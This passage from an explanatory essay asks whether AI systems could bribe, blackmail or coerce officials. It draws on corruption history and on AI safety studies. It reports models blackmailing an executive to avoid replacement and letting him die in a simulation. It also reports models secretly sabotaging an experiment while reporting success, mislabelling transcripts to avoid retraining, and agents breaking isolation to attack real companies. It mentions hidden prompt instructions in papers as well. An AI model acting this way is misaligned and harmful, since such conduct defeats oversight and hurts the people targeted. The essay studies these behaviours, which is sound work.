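Anyone who tried this on a real committee for three cents would probably fail. The members have to believe that the briber would pay $100,000, which the briber hopes never to do. Dal Bó assumes that they believe it, and suggests that a corporation facing one legislature after another could earn a reputation for paying by keeping its promises. An anonymous sender, human or AI, has no such reputation. Tiny bribes also give the members no reason to keep quiet, and any one of the three could expose the scheme by reporting it.

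### What Montesinos paid

Bribes are usually secret, so researchers seldom know their prices. Peru in the 1990s is an exception. Its secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori and bribed judges, politicians and the news media. He kept meticulous records, made the people he bribed sign for what they received, and filmed many of the meetings.

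*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what Montesinos paid to overcome each check on the government. The owner of a television channel received about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician. One channel's bribe was five times the total paid to all the opposition politicians. McMillan and Zoido infer that Montesinos regarded television as the strongest check on his power, because he was willing to pay the most to remove it.

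The size of a bribe also depends on who receives it, as *How to Subvert Democracy: Montesinos in Peru* acknowledges. In a passage quoted in Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy*, the paper reports that judges got one and a half to four times their official salaries, while a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a rich television owner. Part of the hundredfold difference in bribes is therefore due to wealth. The number of possible recipients also matters. A briber who wants a majority in Congress can turn to another member if one asks too much, but every television owner can hold out for more, because a single unbribed channel can broadcast what all the others suppress.

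Judges and politicians probably also accepted low bribes because Montesinos controlled the agency that might have investigated them. This put p close to zero, and the formula then gives a low price even for someone with a lot to lose. An outsider who wanted the same rulings would have had to pay them enough to accept a real risk of prison. Montesinos's prices are therefore a poor guide to what an unknown principal would pay in a country with working prosecutors.

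The arrangement ended after Canal N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bought, broadcast a leaked video on 14 September 2000. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, a congressman elected for the opposition, $15,000 in cash to change sides. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and by the end of November he was in Japan and out of office.

Montesinos recorded his own crimes, probably because each recording gave him leverage over the person in it. Neither party to a bribe can sue if the other cheats, and the recordings solved that problem for years, until one copy leaked. An AI agent that negotiated bribes would create a similar archive automatically, since its messages and payments would pass through computers that keep logs.

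### What AI would change

Choosing whom to approach is the part of bribery where AI could plausibly help most. Suppose that a principal approaches officials one after another until one of them accepts or one reports the offer. If each official accepts with probability a and reports with probability r, the chance that an acceptance comes first is

a / (a + r)

Suppose a briber approaches officials one at a time, and each accepts with probability a, reports the offer with probability r, or refuses without reporting it. The chance that one accepts before any reports is a/(a + r), which is 50% if both probabilities are 20%. If better selection raised a to 40% and cut r to 10%, it would be 80%. For a decision that needs three officials, the chance of getting all three before anyone reports would rise from about 13% to 51%. These probabilities are illustrative, but in this model halving r helps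 the briber as much as doubling a.

It is unclear whether an AI system could reliably identify officials who would take a bribe. It could read more declarations, minutes and news reports than a human researcher, but it would need examples of corrupt officials to learn from, and the known examples are those who were caught. Officials who took bribes without being caught appear in the records as if they were honest. Debt is also a poor sign that an official would take a bribe, because most people in debt would refuse one.

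AI models' advantage in other kinds of persuasion might not carry over to negotiating a bribe. They raised charitable donations more than professional fundraisers did, by supplying facts very quickly. But an official considering a bribe mostly wants to know who is paying and whether it's a trap. A stream of well-written messages from a stranger doesn't resolve either concern, and it creates evidence. A model could help a human briber estimate an official's price or word an offer ambiguously, but someone the official already trusts would still have to make the offer.

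AI would also make it easier to run many small deals at once. A human fixer can manage perhaps a few dozen relationships, whereas an agent could handle thousands of minor requests, such as moving a permit up the queue. Officials may grant these favours for small bribes, because they risk less and may not even think of the favour as corruption. But each extra deal makes it more likely that one will be exposed, and the agent's records could then link it to all the others.

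An agent can spend from an account that someone has given it, but an employer or a bank is likely to ask about a payment of $222,000. If the agent acts for a human principal who has the money, funding the bribe is no harder than it has always been. If it acts on its own, it first has to obtain the money, and theft would start a separate investigation. Officials who take bribes also want to spend them, and an AI system cannot make a large purchase such as a villa inconspicuous. In a corruption case in Albania, investigators found that one of the accused businessmen owned a villa in France worth about €2.6 million, and the authorities froze more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

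### Asking a machine for results

Delegating to AI could make bribery more common, even without making it easier, if people are more willing to have a machine do something dishonest than to do it themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies of this willingness, with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, even if it was false. Some reported the number themselves. Others had a machine report it, which they instructed by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

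The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that about 95% of people were honest when they did the reporting themselves, compared with 12–16% of those who delegated it to a machine and only had to set a goal. Those who set a goal could direct the machine towards profit without telling it to lie. The effect held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

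Other participants gave written instructions to large language models or to human agents. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the two responded very differently. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, reports that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

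A manager who would never tell an employee to pay off an inspector might tell an agent to get the permit by Friday and give it a budget for "facilitation". If the agent then paid the inspector, the manager could say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody had asked for a bribe. US law on bribing foreign officials partly addresses this excuse, since being aware of a high probability that a payment will become a bribe counts as knowledge. But prosecutors would have to show what the manager foresaw, and a goal set on a slider is poor evidence of that.

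Bribery differs from the die-roll studies, however, in its risks and in its need for a second person. Participants cheated researchers out of small sums, at no risk and without anyone else's involvement, whereas someone who delegates a bribe still risks prison, and the official may refuse it. The models tested were also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may be better at recognising dishonest instructions or better at carrying them out. The finding that seems most likely to hold is that people cheated more when they could avoid explicitly telling the model to cheat.

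### Corruption among AI agents

If AI agents come to hold public authority, their own honesty matters too. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) simulates governments in which each agent plays an institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own objectives, powers and constraints. Another program, the Game Master, passes messages between the agents and determines the results of their actions. The researchers ran several AI models under three systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, and gave the agents a written charter in some runs. A separate AI model graded the transcripts for failures of integrity.

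The Game Master never introduces a corrupt offer or steers an agent towards one. It only prevents one agent from forcing another to act. This is sensible because agents that took a scripted bribe might merely be playing along with the script. However, offers then appear only when an agent makes one, so the researchers can't vary the size of a bribe to see when an agent gives in. Grading is also difficult because an AI judge has to distinguish bribes from ordinary political deals, such as a treasury promising parliament a new railway in return for passing its budget.

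*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studies language model agents using a public goods game from economics. Each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and is tempted to let others contribute instead. The researchers added managers, elections and punishments that could be more or less visible to the group, then looked for power-seeking, corruption and coalitions. Economists have run such games with people for decades, so the agents' behaviour can be compared with that of humans. The comparison is limited because language models, unlike human players, don't keep their winnings.

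A more direct test would give an agent two bids for a public contract, one clearly worse than the other, and add a side payment from the worse bidder in half the runs, chosen at random. The agent's corruptibility would then be

P(worse bid wins | payment offered) − P(worse bid wins | no payment offered)

A researcher could vary the size of the payment, how it is disguised and who would receive it. This would raise few ethical problems, unlike an experiment that offers real bribes to civil servants.

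It is unclear how easily an AI system in an official's place could be bribed. It earns no salary and can't be imprisoned, so w, w₀ and F are all zero, and the formula gives a minimum bribe of zero. But it also has no use for money, unless it has acquired goals that money would serve. Whether it accepts a bribe therefore depends entirely on how developers have trained it and what instructions it has, which correspond to conscience and loyalty in a human official.

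### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system with an avatar of a woman in traditional dress. He said it would make public tenders (competitions for government contracts) "100% free of corruption". The European Commission has repeatedly complained about rigged tenders in its reports on Albania, which wants to join the EU. The case for Diella, which its avatar presented to parliament, was that software has no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to.

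Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to the Spanish newspaper El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). So far, the system's practical work has been limited to helping citizens apply for public services online. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* credits this with replacing an old system of bribes for quick documents and appointments. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said that the tender project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

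By then the agency that built and runs Diella was itself under investigation. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors put its director and her deputy under house arrest. They suspect officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros, allegedly in return for bribes. The allegations also include the kidnapping and intimidation of a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender, so the scheme would have combined bribery with coercion. No court has established any of this, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

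Even so, the case shows that when software takes over a decision, the opportunities for corruption shift to the people who control the software. A company that wants to win 100 tenders run by 100 officials, each of whom would take a $222,000 bribe, needs about $22 million and 100 willing officials. If one system scores all the bids, the company needs only one person who can change the system. That person may earn no more than an ordinary official and face no heavier penalty, and so might accept a similar bribe. Whoever writes the scoring criteria, supplies the data or can overrule the result is also worth bribing. Someone inside the agency could also build a lasting preference for one bidder into the system, a small version of what researchers call a secret loyalty.

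Bidders might also try to influence the software directly, without bribing anybody. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them positively. Bidders also have an interest in the outcome, and could hide similar instructions in bids that AI systems will read.

An AI system is easier to test for favouritism than a human official, who can't forget a tender and judge it again. An auditor with access to the system can run the same bids through it a thousand times, swap the companies' names and see whether the winner changes. This would catch a crude preference for one company, but not criteria that someone had written to suit a favoured bidder. The agency would also have to let outsiders examine the version it really uses.

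Albania has not settled who would be legally responsible if Diella, its AI minister, awarded a contract corruptly. The government never named a person as responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. When Diella first appeared, opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if it aided a fraud, and whether that would be the programmer.

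## Whether an AI system would do this on its own initiative

A very capable AI agent might be able to blackmail an official but never try, perhaps because its training makes it refuse. A weaker one might try and do it badly. Most of what researchers know about AI and hacking, persuasion or impersonation concerns what systems can do when a person asks them to, rather than what they do on their own initiative.

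### Why almost any goal might be enough

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that an AI system doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. Suppose that its goal is to cure a disease. It can't do that if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. The same would be true if its goal were to win a trade dispute or prove theorems. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Some officials could stop a system, for example by cancelling a government contract or banning a model. Blackmail, bribery and violence affect what officials do, so a system with a long-range goal would have a reason to use them unless something else counted against doing so.

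How strong that reason is depends on the alternatives. Suppose that an official will switch the system off with probability q, and that the system cares only about a goal it can't pursue afterwards. If it does nothing, it survives with probability 1 − q. If it coerces the official, it survives with probability s, and otherwise people find out and switch it off for certain. Coercion is the better choice if

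s > 1 − q

If q, the system's estimate of the chance that it will be shut down, is 0.3, coercion has to work more than 70% of the time to make sense. The blackmailed official in the earlier example had a 48% chance of keeping quiet for two years. A system that needed two years of silence would therefore have to think shutdown more than 52% likely before blackmail made sense. If shutdown is certain, any chance of success is enough.

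An honest alternative also raises the chance of success that coercion needs. If arguing with the official has a probability h of changing their mind and leaves the AI no worse off when it fails, the threshold becomes 1 − q(1 − h). With q at 0.9, the threshold is 10% if argument never works and 55% if it works half the time.

One objection to the argument is that current systems may not have long-range goals, since a chatbot's work ends with the conversation. This objection was more convincing before companies began selling agents that work for hours or days towards a goal the user has set.

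Another reply is that developers don't pick goals at random from all the possible ones. This limits what follows from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most possible goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumed random goals for the sake of argument and found only one of the tendencies on Bostrom's list, a tendency to preserve one's existing desires. He also found two that were not on it, preferences for choices that keep more options open and for choices that leave less to chance. A preference for leaving less to chance would count against most blackmail, because the outcome depends on whether a frightened person goes to the police.

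A system acting to avoid shutdown may also have better methods than coercion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than deception when AI agents tried to influence other AI agents.

The most important reply is that goals are not the only thing that guides behaviour. Many people have ambitions that blackmail would advance, but most of them never consider it because they think it is wrong. An AI system could have the same kind of constraint. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether training reliably produces one.

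### The simulated company

The best-known test is a June 2025 study of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model itself chooses a harmful act to pursue a goal. The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that oversaw email at an invented company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle Johnson, an executive at the company, but the emails revealed that he was having an affair and was about to replace Alex that day.

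In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer and read the emails on screen. It identified the affair as leverage, considered several options, and sent Johnson a veiled threat a few minutes before the planned shutdown. For the main experiments, the researchers supplied the emails as text so they could run each model 100 times in each condition.

They varied two possible triggers, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. In the goal conflict, the model was instructed to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a global strategy. In a second scenario, a supposed rival firm asked for confidential defence blueprints. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

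| Model | Blackmail, both triggers | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaking blueprints, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

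When the researchers removed both triggers, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 runs. Access to a secret was therefore not enough to make a model use it.

GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to roughly zero when it had no goal to defend. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs in that condition, even though the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. Some models didn't believe the emails' claim, or reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others simply asserted that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning.

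A model that passes a test for blackmail might still betray an official in some other way. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Johnson with the standard prompt (a small addition raised the rate to 12%), but it leaked the blueprints in 44 of 100 runs.

The choice of goal also affected how often the model leaked. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in the blueprint scenario, and each produced some leaks. The rate was 84% when the goal was individual autonomy and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. This supports the claim that many goals can lead to misconduct, but also the reply that a goal can itself limit misconduct.

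Direct instructions reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger anyone and not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In many runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it.

Some hostile acts did not count as blackmail. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and wrote to Johnson's wife about the affair. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the company's employees. Revealing the secret gave up the leverage, so these acts failed as blackmail, but their purpose was to distract or discredit Johnson before he could act, and exposure can do that to an official as well.

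### The executive who could die

Anthropic also built a scenario in which a model could let the executive die. He is trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and an automatic alert is about to call the emergency services. The model can cancel the alert, although its instructions permit this only for false alarms. If the model cancels it, the executive dies and can't replace the model.

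The researchers excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when they had no conflict with the executive, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation. With both triggers present, seven of the ten remaining models cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek-R1, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% for Claude Opus 4 and 54% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 hardly ever cancelled it.

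This is the only result in the study that resembles assassination, and Anthropic describes the set-up as extremely contrived. The scenario removes nearly everything that makes killing an official difficult. An accident has already happened, the model needs no weapon or accomplice, and a single command is enough. The result shows that in 2025 the prospect of a death did not stop most of these models from choosing an act that served their goal. It is not evidence that any of them would have looked for such an opportunity or could have created one.

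The emails also implied that nobody else would carry out the replacement if this executive were gone. A public decision rarely depends on one person. A minister who dies has a successor, usually from the same party and often with the same policy. The investigation into the death would also put the system under far more scrutiny.

### What the 2025 results can't establish

The first problem is that the scenario forced the choice. Anthropic's scenario implied that honest appeals to Johnson had already failed, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that any successor would share Johnson's views. In the terms used above, q was close to 1 and h close to 0. Coercion was therefore the only move that served the goal, and the experiment measured whether anything else held the model back. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often agents would resort to blackmail at work. Anthropic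 writes that models generally preferred ethical methods when they had any.

The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The 96% is therefore the rate for one situation that they had searched for. With 100 runs, its margin of error is only a few percentage points, but that margin applies only to repeated runs of the same prompt. Anthropic had not tuned the prompts to its competitors' models, which makes those models' high rates more surprising but also makes the table a poor ranking of companies.

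A few planted emails also put the shutdown, the affair and the deadline close together, and a model trained on many novels may conclude that it is supposed to use the affair. Anthropic acknowledges this objection. *Teaching Claude Why*, later work by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), gives it some support. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction tend to. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes the results weaker evidence of hidden desires, but an agent that plays a blackmailer while it has access to a real mailbox still sends its victim a real threat.

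A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model stated that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs, and it blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those. This may mean that tests underestimate how often models would blackmail in real situations. But the researchers didn't control which statement the model made, and the runs in which it was already inclined to blackmail may also have been those in which it was inclined to call the situation real. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produces its behaviour.

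The larger difference between this scenario and controlling an official is probably time. Alex had minutes to act and needed one concession, which Johnson had the power to grant. Controlling an official can take months, and the study doesn't test whether a model would keep a plan going for that long. Anthropic notes that its scenarios didn't cover action against someone who poses a later threat rather than an immediate one.

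### How models from 2026 do on the same test

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that none ever blackmailed anyone. The 96% figure therefore does not describe current Claude models.

Kutasov and Jermyn's team traced the earlier behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools. The models had learned to refuse a harmful request from a user, but not what to do when they faced a dilemma themselves.

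A score of zero still does not prove that a model is safe, partly for statistical reasons. If a model blackmails no one in 100 runs, its true rate of blackmail in that situation could still be as high as about 3%. A company running 10,000 agents in comparable situations would want much stronger evidence.

A more serious concern is that a model can do well on the test because it was trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios very similar to the evaluation reduced blackmail without improving behaviour on other measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on those scenarios, so the perfect scores of later models are better evidence. However, the blackmail scenario has been famous since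 June 2025, and models trained on later text may recognise it. Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action on its own.

That record also covers only the models of one company, which graded them itself. For other developers, the most useful evidence from 2026 comes from different scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and several versions of Claude.

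In one simulation, an AI research agent objects to an experiment on another model, and the project's leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It hid the interference in 11 of those runs, for instance by making the procedure do nothing and then reporting success. Of the other 11 models compared, only Kimi K2.6 sabotaged the work secretly, in one of 20 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

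Some models also acted against their users for ethical reasons. In a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a company founder mislead his investors, but in another run it contacted the company's lawyer and warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. An agent in a minister's office might do something similar if it believed it had found corruption. It could be wrong, and the minister would have no warning.

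Lynch and colleagues found a subtler case in models that grade other models' behaviour. They asked Claude models to label transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, sometimes an instruction to help surveil citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it did so in 16.7%. With a stricter definition of the label, the rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model often declined to answer.

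In the 2025 study, models defended either a goal given in their instructions or their own continued operation. Here nobody had given them a goal to defend, and they acted on preferences that apparently came from training. That makes these results more relevant to a system acting for its own ends, although the acts were much milder than blackmail and usually took the form of quiet non-cooperation. A government that relied on such systems might see them fail to carry out a decision long before it saw one threaten a minister.

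The closest case to coercion of a decision-maker in these runs involved a person directing the model. Lynch and colleagues report that in one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. This is misuse, since the user wanted the blackmail, but a similar file would be just as useful against a member of a planning committee.

All these results come from a deliberate search for failures, with about 20 runs per model in the first two scenarios. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. Unlike Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail study, it misbehaved about as often when it mentioned a possible test (7 secret sabotages in 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 in 8), so suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better.

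### Rewarding a model for breaking rules

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outcomes so that the model produces more of them. If the reward is badly designed, a model may learn that breaking rules earns reward, and researchers have worried that it would then become more willing to do other harmful things, such as blackmail.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model. They first trained versions of it to follow written rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the models either for answering disguised harmful requests or for cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards, they tested them on a slightly modified version of the 2025 scenarios.

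No model blackmailed anyone. Before the training that rewarded rule-breaking, the models let the executive die in only 2 of 1,676 runs. However, the overall rate of harmful acts rose after the researchers rewarded harmful answers. The published examples are leaks of confidential documents. The rate was 6 to 11 percentage points lower in a comparison that used similar training without the harmful requests, so rewarding harmful answers probably caused the increase. Rewarding cheating on programming tasks had a smaller effect.

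This paper is not evidence that bad rewards produce blackmail, nor is it strong evidence that they don't. The model never blackmailed anyone, before or after the training. It has 20 billion parameters and doesn't think of using the affair in the first place, so its behavior doesn't show what a larger model would do after the same training.

The finding about reasoning may matter more. When the models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply in 92% of cases, for example because a crime was non-violent. These models had kept their rules but found exceptions to them. The figure for the original model after the same rewards was 34%. A rule against coercing people would be vulnerable in the same way, since a system could describe a threat as a warning, or an official as a danger to the public.

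### What agents have done outside simulations

In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use. It now knows of at least one, but nobody has reported an AI system blackmailing, bribing or attacking an official on its own initiative.

The incident that most resembles coercion involved matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected a code change submitted by an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

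This resembles pressure on an official, on a very small scale. Someone with authority made a decision, and an agent seeking a different one attacked his reputation. It was inept as blackmail because the agent published first and so had little left to threaten him with. It is also hard to know from outside how much of such behaviour comes from the model and how much from its owner's instructions.

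The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report on 122 runs also includes pressure on a real software maintainer. Maintainers are exposed to such pressure because they work in public and by text, often alone. A local councillor or junior permit officer has much less protection than a senior official, who has staff to read the mail and a press office that deals with hostile articles every day. An agent that did to a councillor or permit officer what the OpenClaw agent did to the maintainer might well succeed.

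A far larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Khursheed and colleagues cite METR's finding that these agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

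The attack bears on inclination because nobody asked for it, the agents knew it was outside their task, and the target was a real company. But the agents did not threaten anyone or try to influence anyone's decisions, and their goal was narrow and came from the test itself. They did carry out what would be the first part of an operation against an official, breaking into a system to get information. To go on to harm the official, an agent would also need a reason to take an interest in the official and the willingness to use what it had stolen against a person.

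The earlier calculations about a hundred attempts assumed that each attempt was independent. Copies of one model in the same situation are not independent, and these could also communicate. If one copy of a widely used model found a reason to coerce officials, hundreds of others might find the same reason at the same time. But they would probably be easier to discover, because a plan involving 700 agents leaves many records.

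Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. According to Khursheed, Morris and Roger, a Claude model justified continuing to attack real targets during these incidents by arguing that they were simulated. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed less often when it stated that it was in a test, which suggested that such a belief might make a model more careful. In these incidents, the belief was false and had the opposite effect. An agent with access to an official's real correspondence could make the same mistake and send him a real threat.

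## Whether such acts could add up to control of a government

Governments replace officials who die, resign or go to prison, and most carry on much as before. For separate crimes to become a catastrophe, they would have to add up to state capture, in which a private party controls public decisions through bribes, threats or loyalists it has placed in office. Nobody has attempted this with AI, so the evidence comes from past cases involving assassins, mafias and coup plotters, and from forecasts of AI capabilities.

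### What the death of a leader changes

After Abraham Lincoln's murder in 1865, the British politician Benjamin Disraeli said that assassination had never changed the history of the world. This is hard to check, because people tend to attack leaders in times of crisis, when a country may be about to change anyway. For example, attempts on national leaders are more than twice as likely in wartime.

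*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) dealt with this problem by comparing leaders who died with leaders who survived by luck. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him flying, so he had left to catch a train. If chance decides whether a leader survives, events in the countries whose leaders survived show what would have happened in the other countries without the death.

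Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them and killed the leader in 59 of those, just under a quarter. Before the attempts, the countries whose leaders died were much like those whose leaders survived. Of eight characteristics, including the system of government and the leader's age, only population differed by more than chance would easily explain.

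When an autocrat died, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than when one survived. The difference remained after ten years but had largely faded after twenty. In democracies, the leader's death made no difference to the system of government.

These results suggest that killing a leader is a poor way to take control of a government, because where the killing changed the system at all, it tended to make power less concentrated. But the study measures the form of government, not its policies. One of the 59 leaders in the study is Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister who was murdered in 1995 by an opponent of his peace policy. Israel remained a democracy, but six months later its voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of that policy. Suicide bombings in early 1996 also contributed to the result, so it is hard to say how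 much the assassin achieved.

An assassin can't count on succeeding, either. Jones and Olken estimate, more tentatively, that a failed attempt makes an autocracy about 1 point less likely to democratise than a year without an attempt. With a one-in-four chance of success, the average effect of trying is

0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5 percentage points

and across all countries it is close to zero. An attempt makes the future less predictable without reliably pushing it in any direction.

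Jones and Olken left out plots that the authorities uncovered before an attack, so the success rate for all plots must be lower than a quarter. They also left out coups, in which someone kills or tries to kill a leader to take power, though these are the cases most relevant to control of a government. Coup plotters have often succeeded, but they usually had soldiers to hold the capital afterwards.

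### Mafia campaigns against politicians

A criminal organisation may want only to influence a government, which is easier than replacing it. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, studied the victims of the Sicilian Mafia since the Second World War. In the year before an election, the Mafia killed more people in politics, such as candidates and activists, but not more judges or businesspeople. One additional political murder in a municipality cut the local vote share of left-wing parties, which the Mafia opposed, by 2.4 percentage points on average.

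The murders also affected politicians who were not victims. In about 300,000 pages of parliamentary debates, members from Sicily talked more about the Mafia after it committed murders around an election, but less if the victims were politicians. Both effects were stronger among left-wing members, who were the most likely to be the next victims.

On 1 May 1947, days after the left had won Sicily's regional election, gunmen killed eleven people at a left-wing celebration at Portella della Ginestra. A year later, the left's share of the Sicilian vote had fallen from 30.4% to 20.9%. This drop alone does not show that the massacre changed votes, because the second election was a national one at the start of the Cold War, and many Italians far from Sicily also voted against the Communists. Better evidence is that the swing against the left was larger in municipalities closer to the massacre.

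Alesina and colleagues explain the effect of violence by treating it as a signal of a group's strength. Suppose a group gains G if politicians believe it is strong, and loses v divided by its strength if it commits an amount of violence v. A weak group of strength w has no reason to fake strength if v/w is at least G, so the smallest convincing amount is v = wG. A stronger group, of strength s, loses only wG/s by committing that much. If it is four times as strong as the weak group, it loses a quarter of G and has a net gain of three quarters of G.

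An act of intimidation signals that a group is strong if a weak group couldn't carry it out. Anyone can use an AI system to write a threatening message with almost no money or effort, so the message gives an official no reason to think that the sender is strong. AI could therefore produce many more threats while making each one less frightening. This would weaken threats from a new group more than threats from an organisation already known for murder.

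Violence can also provoke a reaction that leaves the attackers worse off. In May 1992 the Mafia killed Giovanni Falcone, a judge whose work had sent hundreds of its members to prison, and in July it killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino. The government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily. Parliament approved tougher measures that had stalled before Borsellino's death, including holding Mafia prisoners under Article 41-bis, a harsh prison regime. In January 1993 police arrested Totò Riina, the boss who had ordered the killings.

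The Mafia responded by trying to intimidate national politicians into abolishing Article 41-bis, and in 1993 its bombs killed ten people in Florence and Milan. That November, the justice minister let the regime lapse for well over a hundred prisoners, and he later said he had hoped to prevent more bombings. But Article 41-bis is still in force, Riina died in custody in 2017, and his successor, Bernardo Provenzano, was more restrained in using violence against politicians.

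The Medellín drug cartel in Colombia was more successful for a time. To stop the country extraditing traffickers to the United States, it killed the justice minister Rodrigo Lara, the leading presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán and hundreds of lower-ranking politicians and officials. Colombia's 1991 constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens until 1997. By then the cartel had collapsed and its leader, Pablo Escobar, was dead.

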